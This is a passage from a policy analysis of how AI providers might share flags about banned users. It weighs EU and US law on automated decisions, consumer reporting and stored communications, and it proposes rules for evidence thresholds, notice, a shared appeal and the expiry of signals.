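AI providers that exchange flags could create the same gap. Suppose the originator's classifier flags the researcher, no person reads the conversation, and the recipient refuses anyone with such a flag. By the court's reasoning, the originator may have made an automated decision about the researcher's account with the recipient. The originator would then need one of the permitted grounds and would usually have to offer a human review. If the recipient investigated each flag properly, this reasoning would no longer apply, because the recipient would not be drawing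 strongly on the originator's output.

No EU court is known to have applied the ruling to bans by AI providers. It is unclear whether a flag is comparable to a probability of repayment, although a classifier usually produces a score before the provider turns it into a flag. It is also unclear whether losing access to a chatbot affects someone as seriously as being refused a loan. It might for a programmer who depends on a coding agent, but it probably wouldn't for a casual user with five alternatives. That user would have a stronger case if sharing flags led all five providers to ban them.

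A later case suggests that the contract at stake needn't be large. In C-203/22 (2025), an Austrian woman had failed an automated credit check for a phone contract costing €10 a month. The court held that the credit company had to explain, in terms she could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. However, the court was not asked whether the refusal was serious enough.

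On the same day as the first SCHUFA ruling, the court held that credit bureaux can't keep data about a person's discharge from bankruptcy after the public register has deleted it. SCHUFA had kept these entries for three years, while the register kept them for six months. By analogy, an exchange would find it hard to defend keeping a flag after the provider that issued it has deleted it.

### The Digital Services Act

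The EU's Digital Services Act gives users rights when a service restricts their accounts, but the rights depend on the type of service. A *hosting service*, which stores information at a user's request, must explain why it suspended or closed an account, including the facts behind the decision, the rule it says the user broke, and whether software was involved. An *online platform*, a hosting service that also spreads users' content to the public, must also let users appeal internally for at least six months after the decision. Qualified staff must supervise the appeals, and software alone can't decide them. Users can then go to an outside dispute body such as Appeals Centre Europe. Most duties specific to platforms don't apply to small companies.

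Chatbots fit the categories in the EU's Digital Services Act poorly. A provider that stores someone's conversations is arguably hosting them, which would bring in the duty to give reasons. The rules on appeals may cover only features such as a public directory of custom chatbots, because private conversations don't reach the public. The Commission can designate a search engine as "very large" once it has 45 million monthly EU users, and ChatGPT's search feature has far more. Designation brings duties to assess and reduce risks to society, but not the platform rules on individual appeals.

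Even where the Act applies, it would mostly help with the first ban. It requires a service to give reasons when it restricts a user because of information the user provided. A new applicant has usually provided no content, so a second provider that turned the researcher away might owe no explanation under the Act. The GDPR's rules on notice and access would matter more then.

### Would an exchange be a consumer reporting agency?

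US law has no general equivalent of the GDPR. The Fair Credit Reporting Act would give a flagged person the strongest federal protection, through its duties of accuracy, notice and correction, but it applies only to reports from a *consumer reporting agency*. An exchange of flags would meet some parts of that definition more easily than others.

1. *The organisation works for fees or dues, or as a nonprofit cooperative.* Almost any exchange would meet this condition, including one run by a nonprofit such as the Frontier Model Forum.
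2. *It regularly assembles or evaluates information about consumers in order to supply reports to others.* A central database of flags would do this. A system in which two providers compare encrypted lists directly might have nobody in the middle who assembles anything.
3. *The information bears on matters such as a person's character, general reputation or personal characteristics.* An accusation of fraud or malware development very likely does. A bare network address probably doesn't.
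4. *The recipients use it, or the organisation expects them to use it, to decide whether the person is eligible for credit, insurance, a job or certain other things.* The other things include a business transaction that the consumer initiates.

The last part is the hardest. Someone who signs up for a paid chatbot has arguably initiated a transaction, and the provider receiving the flag uses it to decide whether to accept them. That would make an exchange similar to ChexSystems, which reports on people who want bank accounts. But the exchange could reply that Congress was concerned with credit, insurance and jobs, and that access to a chatbot isn't comparable. It could also argue that many accounts are for business, while the Act covers consumers.

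A disclaimer would not determine whether a service for sharing flagged-user signals is a consumer reporting agency. The people-search website Spokeo paid $800,000 in 2012 to settle FTC allegations that it was one, even though its terms said it was not.

The Act excludes a company's report of its own dealings with a consumer from the definition of a consumer report. It therefore probably wouldn't apply if the originator told another provider directly that it had banned the researcher. If the recipient passed the flag to a third provider, it would be reporting someone else's experience and would lose the exclusion. This gives providers a legal reason to share first-hand signals rather than copies, which can also create false agreement between providers.

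No court appears to have decided whether an exchange of flags between AI providers, or between social platforms, falls under the Act.

### What US law lets a provider disclose

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what companies that carry or store the public's electronic communications may disclose. These companies may give records about a customer, such as an email address or the date of a ban, to anyone except the government, but they may not knowingly disclose the contents of the customer's messages unless an exception applies.

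It is less clear whether a reason code is a record or contents. The law defines contents as including "any information concerning the substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. "Banned on 3 March" is a record, but "Banned for asking how a virus hides from antivirus software" is arguably contents because it describes what the researcher wrote. "Malware development" lies somewhere between the two. It is also unclear whether a hash of a prompt is contents, because a recipient that holds the same text can recognise it.

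Several exceptions might allow a provider to send the conversation itself. The user can consent, and a provider could argue that users consent by accepting a privacy policy that mentions industry peers, though a court might require clearer consent. A provider may also disclose contents where necessary to protect its own rights or property. This exception covers distillation better than scams, since sending a competitor evidence about a scammer protects the competitor and its customers.

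The exception for emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury covers only disclosures to the government. A provider that feared a shooting could send the conversation to the police under this exception, but not to another provider that might hold the rest of the evidence. To share the conversation, the providers would need the user's consent or a different exception. Alternatively, each could contact the police.

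It is also unclear whether the Act covers chatbots. Congress wrote it for email and remote data processing, where a company handles messages for someone else. A chatbot provider could argue that it is the intended recipient of the user's messages, and the Act lets a recipient consent to disclosure. The Act's remote processing provisions protect contents only if the company has no authority to access them for purposes beyond storage and processing, and a provider that trains models on conversations may have that authority. No appellate court is known to have resolved these questions.

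The Act sets minimum damages for unlawful sharing at $1,000 for each person entitled to recover, although courts disagree on whether people must first prove an actual loss. If a provider unlawfully shared the conversations of 10,000 flagged users and all of them could recover, it would owe at least $10 million, even if the flags were correct.

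## Rules for an exchange: use, notice, appeal and expiry

An exchange could obey the law and still shut out thousands of innocent people. Antitrust and privacy law limit what providers may agree on and disclose, but they rarely specify how sure a recipient must be before it acts on a signal. Outside Europe, they also give most flagged users no right to notice or an appeal. The providers would have to write their own rules on certainty, notice and appeal.

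### Five designs

The main choices are what the exchange carries and what a recipient may do with it.

| Design | Whom it catches | What a mistake costs | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | Abusers that each provider detects by itself | Usually one account | The provider that made the mistake |
| Techniques only | Anyone who uses a known jailbreak or query pattern | Recipients refuse some harmless prompts | Any recipient, by testing the technique |
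| Identifiers of organised groups | Campaigns that reuse accounts, servers or resellers | Bystanders who share an address or card with the group come under suspicion | The originator, or a recipient that can examine the traffic |
| Individual signals used as leads | Abusers who reuse their own details | The person undergoes a review, and loses an account if the recipient repeats the mistake | The recipient for its own decision, the originator for the signal |
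| Common automatic block list | The same abusers, but faster | The person loses every account at once | The originator, after which every recipient has to undo its block |

A block list has very little advantage over sharing leads. Both carry the same signals about the same people, so the only gains are speed and the money saved on reviewers. In the earlier example of a million people with five accounts each, innocent people lost about 5,000 accounts without sharing, 6,000 if recipients investigated and 25,000 if they copied every ban. A provider that needs to act quickly can hold an application for a day or two while someone reviews the signal.

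The safest form of sharing covers only techniques, but it misses abusers who don't use a special technique, such as most romance scammers. Sharing the identifiers of groups works only if providers agree on what a group is. Without a definition, such as a minimum number of accounts acting together, an originator could describe one person with two email addresses as a group.

Refusing to share signals can also harm people outside the system. If a provider bans a scammer without warning the others, the scammer can move to another provider and defraud someone there. Nobody has published an estimate of how often this happens.

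One existing arrangement fits none of the five designs. Google Cloud sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as well as Google's own. For the most advanced of these, it logs every prompt and answer, and both Google and the company that made the model run automated tools on the logs to find abuse. Customers who want Claude Fable 5 must agree to share the data with Anthropic. Two AI providers can therefore examine the same conversations, which come mostly from businesses. Each can judge the evidence for itself, which would not be possible in an exchange that shared only flags.

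### How sure a provider should be

Suppose a flagged person is an abuser with probability *P*. Let *B* be the harm that acting prevents if they are an abuser, and *C* the harm that acting does if they are innocent. On average, acting prevents *P* × *B* of harm and causes (1 − *P*) × *C*. It does more good than harm when *PB* is greater than (1 − *P*)*C*, or equivalently when

*P* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

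The malware detector in the earlier example flagged 900 abusers and 9,999 innocent people, so *P* was about 8%. Refusing all of them makes sense only if missing an abuser is at least about 11 times as bad as refusing an innocent person (9,999 ÷ 900).

The same signal can justify a review but not a ban, because a review harms an innocent person much less. In the earlier invented example, an abuser did $1,000 of harm and a wrongful refusal did $550. Suppose also that a review costs $10 and reaches the right answer 95% of the time.

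| Action | Harm prevented if the person is an abuser | Harm done if the person is innocent | Worth doing when *P* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the account and refuse it if the reviewer confirms the abuse | $940 (95% of $1,000, less $10) | $37.50 ($10, plus 5% of $550) | 4% |
| Refuse without a review | $1,000 | $550 | 35% |

At 8%, the provider should review the account rather than refuse it outright. A flag that is 50% likely to be right is above both thresholds, but a review is still better because it avoids most wrongful refusals. On these figures, refusing without a review is better only when *P* is above about 90%.

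The result depends on how well the reviewer can tell the two kinds of user apart. If the reviewer could clear only half the innocent people, because the deciding fact wasn't in the conversation, the review would be worth doing only for signals above 23%. An 8% signal would then justify neither step, and the provider would do better to watch how the person used the account.

Different kinds of abuse need very different thresholds because *B* varies so much. A spammer might do $50 of harm before the next provider noticed, so refusing them without a review requires a probability of about 92%. For a suspected biological weapon, suppose an attack would do $10 billion of harm and refusing a real abuser has a one in 100,000 chance of preventing it. *B* is then $100,000, and the threshold drops to about 0.5%.

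Taken literally, that threshold would let providers refuse about 180 innocent people for every abuser. Many of them would be biologists, and the cost of shutting out a vaccine researcher is much higher than $550. If that cost were $50,000, the threshold would rise to 33%. Both numbers are guesses, so whoever chooses them largely decides the outcome. An exchange should therefore publish the thresholds it uses for each type of violation and let outsiders challenge them.

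A provider can often avoid the choice by imposing a restriction narrower than a ban. It could refuse a flagged biologist's questions about altering pathogens and leave the rest of the account alone, which keeps most of *B* and removes most of *C*. Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes similar graduated steps for developers who use Gemini in their own software. Google may email the developer to understand the use, then limit or suspend access, and close the account only as a last resort for serious violations. Closure can extend to other Google services.

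The formula also has a moral limit because it adds up gains and losses that fall on different people, so its result can favor refusing an innocent person for the benefit of strangers. Even if refusal is the right decision, that person has a strong claim to know about it and to challenge it.

### Before an originator sends a signal

Copied flags can look like independent evidence, as they did when providers A and B each relied on the other's ban. To prevent this, every signal should carry a reference number for the original flag, and any provider that acts on the signal should record that number with its own decision. If B bans someone because of A's flag, and a third provider bans them because of B's ban, all three bans will share one number. A reviewer can then see that there was only one accusation, and each provider can find its decision if A withdraws the flag.

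The number won't help if a recipient wrongly believes that it reached its own conclusion. A reviewer who knows that a competitor has banned someone may read an ambiguous conversation less charitably. A recipient could test for this by mixing the matched accounts with randomly chosen ones and giving them to some reviewers without saying which are which. If those reviewers confirm abuse in the matched accounts less often than informed reviewers do, the signals are influencing the informed reviewers.

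A minimum standard of evidence for sharing would keep out flags too weak to justify naming anyone. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) argues that voluntary sharing is generally a better channel than formal incident reporting for false positives and other early warnings. That is sensible for a strange prompt, which engineers at several companies can study without hurting anybody, but a weak signal about a person can hurt them as soon as a recipient acts on it.

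The standard could require that a trained person has read the conversation, that the violation is on an agreed list of serious types, and that the originator has checked a random sample of its flags of that type to find out how often they are right. In the malware example, one human reviewer raised precision from 8% to 63%. If another equally accurate reviewer independently checked the confirmed flags, about 812 abusers and 25 innocent people would remain flagged, a precision of 97%. Real reviewers would do worse, because neither would see evidence outside the conversation, such as the employer's letter.

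The standard would also exclude flags that nobody can check. In August, OpenAI previewed a system for business customers whose prompts it does not retain. The system would send OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without exposing the customer's content, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). This protects privacy, and the signal may be enough for OpenAI to start asking questions. But OpenAI's staff could not read the conversation behind the signal, so they should not pass it to a competitor as a finding about a person.

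### Independent review by the recipient

Independent review by each company keeps one company's mistake from spreading to the others. Lantern's version of this rule relies on an account history, which a new applicant doesn't have. An AI provider could instead open the applicant's account with limits on the riskiest uses, monitor it for a set period such as 30 days, and lift the limits if it found no misuse.

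When people use AI at work, their employer may be the best reviewer of flagged activity. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system the company is introducing that works this way. Automated tools check a customer's recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials and attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities. The flags go directly to the customer, whose own staff investigate, and no Anthropic employee needs to read anything. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, had asked for this because their rules limit who may see their data.

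The arrangement would work well for the security researcher in the earlier example. Their employer could confirm in minutes that it had approved the work, which no reviewer at an AI company could tell from the conversation. The arrangement would be useless against a company set up to abuse the model, because the abuser would be reviewing themselves. An exchange could accept an employer's answer from established customers and ask new ones for further evidence.

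### Notice and secrecy

The researcher lost two services without learning that the refusals were connected. A notice would fix this by stating the originator, the type of violation, the date and how to appeal. The provider that receives the signal should send one whenever the signal contributes to a refusal, as US lenders must when they turn someone down because of a credit report.

A general statement that sharing takes place is much less useful. The Frontier Model Forum's *Privacy Notice* states that the Forum processes personal data when it helps its member firms share information about threats, but readers can't tell from this whether the Forum has handled their own data.

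Notice can also help an offender. A person who learns that their email address is on a list will use another one, and a detailed reason may reveal how the provider caught them. If the police are watching a suspected attacker, notice from the provider could ruin the investigation.

This objection is weaker once the originator has closed the account, because the person already knows they have been caught and learns little from being told that other providers have the flag. A serious abuser would assume the flag had been shared and use a new identity. Secrecy matters more while the account is open and the provider is still investigating, or when the exact reason would expose a detection method. The notice can usually protect the method by giving the type of violation without the evidence.

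For the remaining cases, an exchange could delay the notice. The originator would write down why telling the person would cause harm, and the delay would end after a fixed time, say 90 days, unless someone outside the company approved an extension. If the investigation found nothing, the originator would delete the signal and tell the person what had happened. A deadline matters because secrecy also hides mistakes from the people who make them, as in the Ibrahim case, where the FBI agent did not learn of his mistake for eight years.

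During the delay, an independent reviewer could read the evidence and argue the person's side. This would catch careless accusations, such as a flag on someone who had quoted a news story about an attack. It would work less well for violations that depend on intent, because the reviewer can't ask the person for the fact that would clear them.

A provider can sometimes learn that fact without revealing the flag. It could ask everyone who wants help with malware analysis about their job and their authority to do the work, and compare the answers with what it knows. Some liars would pass, but an honest researcher would have a chance to explain before losing anything.

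### One appeal and confirmed corrections

If each provider runs its own appeals, a wrongly flagged person has to win the same appeal several times, and each reviewer may treat other providers' rejections as evidence that the flag was right. An exchange should have one appeal, heard by people who work for none of its members. These reviewers would not see which other providers had acted on the flag. They would read the original conversation with the user's consent, which would remove much of the legal difficulty of sharing it.

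The result of an appeal should bind every recipient, but only on whether the signal stands. A recipient that relied on a withdrawn signal would have to reopen the case and decide without it, while one that had found abuse on its own service could keep its ban. Requiring every member to take the customer back would be an agreement about whom to serve, which is suspect under antitrust law.

Credit bureaux normally have 30 days to investigate a dispute, and an appeal could have the same deadline. If the originator could not produce its evidence by then, the signal would lapse.

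The appeal panel's workload depends on how many signals members share. Lantern's participants shared about 7,000 account signals in 2025. If members of an AI exchange shared as many, and people appealed 3.5% of them, the rate for Anthropic's bans, the panel would hear roughly 245 cases a year. Anthropic alone received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, so no panel could give proper hearings if members shared every ban.

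A successful appeal does little for the user if recipients don't act on the correction. In the earlier example, four recipients that were each 90% reliable all acted on a correction only 66% of the time. Suppose the exchange requires each recipient to confirm that it has deleted the signal and reopened any decision based on it, and resends the correction to any that don't. After a second attempt with the same success rate, each recipient will have acted 99% of the time, and all four 96% of the time. After a third, all four will have acted 99.6% of the time. Retrying helps less when failures have a lasting cause, such as a recipient that no longer knows which bans came from the signal, which is another reason to record the original flag's number.

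### Penalties, audits and test entries

An originator loses nothing by sending bad flags, so the exchange could track how often recipients and the appeal panel reject each member's signals for each type of violation, and stop a member from sending signals of a type it gets wrong too often. It could also make the member compensate people it flagged without meeting the minimum standard.

Heavy penalties might lead providers to send nothing, since they gain little from warning their competitors. Gekker and colleagues argue that companies will take part only if they are confident that doing so won't expose them to disproportionate legal, reputational or competitive risk. An exchange could punish carelessness, such as skipping the human review or ignoring a correction, and tolerate honest mistakes that members fix quickly.

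Rejected signals and successful appeals reveal only the mistakes that someone noticed. An outside auditor would find others by checking the evidence behind a random sample of signals. If about 5% of signals were wrong, a sample of around 460 would normally be enough to estimate the error rate to within two percentage points. The auditor should publish the results for each member, because a single average would hide a careless member.

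Auditors may not be able to tell from the files whether recipients investigate flags. To test this, volunteers could open ordinary-looking accounts, use them harmlessly and let the exchange circulate false flags about them. If a recipient refused a volunteer without investigating, that would be evidence of automatic blocking. The exchange could later withdraw the flags to see which recipients restored access.

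These tests measure how recipients handle signals, not how accurate originators are, and they take up reviewers' time. Small tests also leave a lot of uncertainty. If recipients cleared all 100 volunteers in a test, the true rate of wrongful refusal could still be as high as 3%.

### How long a signal should last

Signals become less reliable with age because phone numbers, addresses and cards pass to other people. If 10% of identifiers change hands each year, 59% still belong to the same person after five years (0.9⁵). The table below assumes that 90% of the original flags were correct, and that the new holder of an identifier is as likely as the old one to apply for an account.

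| Years since the flag | Identifiers that still belong to the same person | Matches that point to a real abuser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81% |
| 2 | 81% | 73% |
| 5 | 59% | 53% |
| 7 | 48% | 43% |

Real matches would be less accurate than this, because abusers drop their identifiers sooner than honest people do and may also stop offending. If 30% of abusers stopped each year, the share of matches that pointed to a current abuser would fall to 36% after two years and 23% after three. The earlier example required at least 35% to refuse people without a review, so a signal would barely qualify after two years and would fall short after three. Network addresses change hands much faster. If half of them did so each month, the precision of a signal that started at 90% would fall below 35% in about six weeks.

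AI providers already limit how long they keep material about flagged users. Anthropic publishes its limits in *How long do you store my data?* and, for its most capable models, in *Covered Models*. OpenAI publishes the limits for its API, through which other companies' software uses its models, in a guide for developers.

| Service | What the provider keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, personal accounts | Flagged chats | Up to 2 years |
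| Claude, personal accounts | Safety scores for flagged chats | Up to 7 years |
| Claude Fable and Mythos | All prompts and answers | At least 30 days, longer during a safety investigation |
| ChatGPT, personal accounts | Data from banned accounts | No stated limit |
| OpenAI's API | Abuse-monitoring logs, which can include prompts and classifier results | Up to 30 days by default, longer if needed to prevent harm |
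| Gemini apps | Chats that human reviewers have seen | Up to 3 years, even if the user deletes them |
| Gemini API | Prompts and answers | 55 days |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Prompts logged after a classifier detects suspicious activity | Up to 90 days |

The retention periods have exceptions. Anthropic may keep chats for longer where necessary to combat violations, and Google makes a similar exception for preventing fraud and abuse. Some business customers can arrange for OpenAI or Anthropic to keep nothing. OpenAI lists factors that determine how long it keeps personal data, including its sensitivity and the risk of harm, but a banned user can't work out from them when their data will be deleted.

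Anthropic's two limits create a problem for any exchange because, after two years, it may have deleted a conversation but still hold the classifier's score. If it sent a signal in year four, nobody could reread the conversation to check whether the classifier was right, and the flagged user could not effectively appeal. For OpenAI's API, the evidence could normally be gone after a month.

An originator should therefore keep the conversation when it sends a signal, and the signal should expire when the originator deletes the conversation. The originator will then keep some sensitive conversations longer than it otherwise would, which is a loss of privacy. The minimum standard limits that loss by keeping the number of signals small.

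Within that limit, expiry should depend on the severity of the violation and the type of identifier. The periods below are illustrative.

| Violation | Email address, phone number or card | Network address |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 3 months | 1 week |
| Fraud | 1 year | 1 month |
| Planned violence or weapons | 2 years, renewable after a new human review | 1 month |

Graver violations justify longer expiry periods because the threshold for acting is lower, so a less reliable signal is still useful. Longer periods are also easier to justify if recipients use signals only as leads. On the assumptions above, a flag on a phone number would justify a review for nearly seven years if the reviewer could still find evidence. If a signal about a grave violation can be renewed only after a new review, it stays in use only when someone has checked that the evidence still exists and that the identifier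 still belongs to the same person.

By comparison, the fraud databases keep many entries for five or six years, regardless of the type of identifier. An AI exchange should also require recipients to lift any ban based on a signal when that signal expires, unless they have since found evidence of their own.

### Proposals for an AI information-sharing centre

Someone would have to hold the list, run the appeals and enforce the rules. Many industries share warnings about cyberattacks through an *information sharing and analysis centre* (ISAC), usually a member-funded nonprofit. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an ISAC for AI. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan divided the job among the White House's cyber director, the Department of Homeland Security and a Commerce Department centre that works on AI standards.

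Progress has been slow. In February 2026, a senior official at the US cybersecurity agency described the effort as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). CNAS (2026) pointed out in March that the plan also depends on companies volunteering information under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which Congress has been renewing for short periods. A federal clearinghouse proposed in a later executive order would coordinate work on software vulnerabilities, according to the Internet Governance Project (2026), so it would not handle flagged users.

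Experts also disagree about whether AI needs its own centre. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's existing body, argues against one in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) call for a new centre with a wider membership than the Action Plan's, which they say covers critical industries that use AI but leaves out the companies that build the most advanced models. Their centre would include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the large cloud companies, and agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency. It would also give developers legal protection when they share information about attacks on their models.

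That membership would suit warnings about hackers who attack AI companies, but not signals about customers. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, a provider may give a customer's records to a competitor but generally not to the government without legal process. A centre with the FBI as a member could therefore not simply circulate a list of banned users. Government membership would also make mistakes more harmful, because a wrongly flagged person could face an investigation as well as a closed account. Providers sharing signals about individuals would need a separate channel without government members, and could refer urgent threats directly to the police.

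Gekker and colleagues set out the most detailed rules for such a body. They recommend stating what information is out of scope, restricting how members use what they receive, and giving members different levels of access. They also warn that the system would be a valuable target. That risk is more serious for a list of people, since a thief could use it to expose or blackmail everyone accused of a serious offence. A central operator could reduce the risk by answering queries about particular applicants and never sending members the whole list.

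Gekker and colleagues propose safeguards for proprietary information and for members that report in good faith, but no notice or appeal for a person a member has named. An information-sharing centre built to their design could carry techniques and the indicators of organised groups. Its members would have to add protections for individual customers before it carried signals about them.
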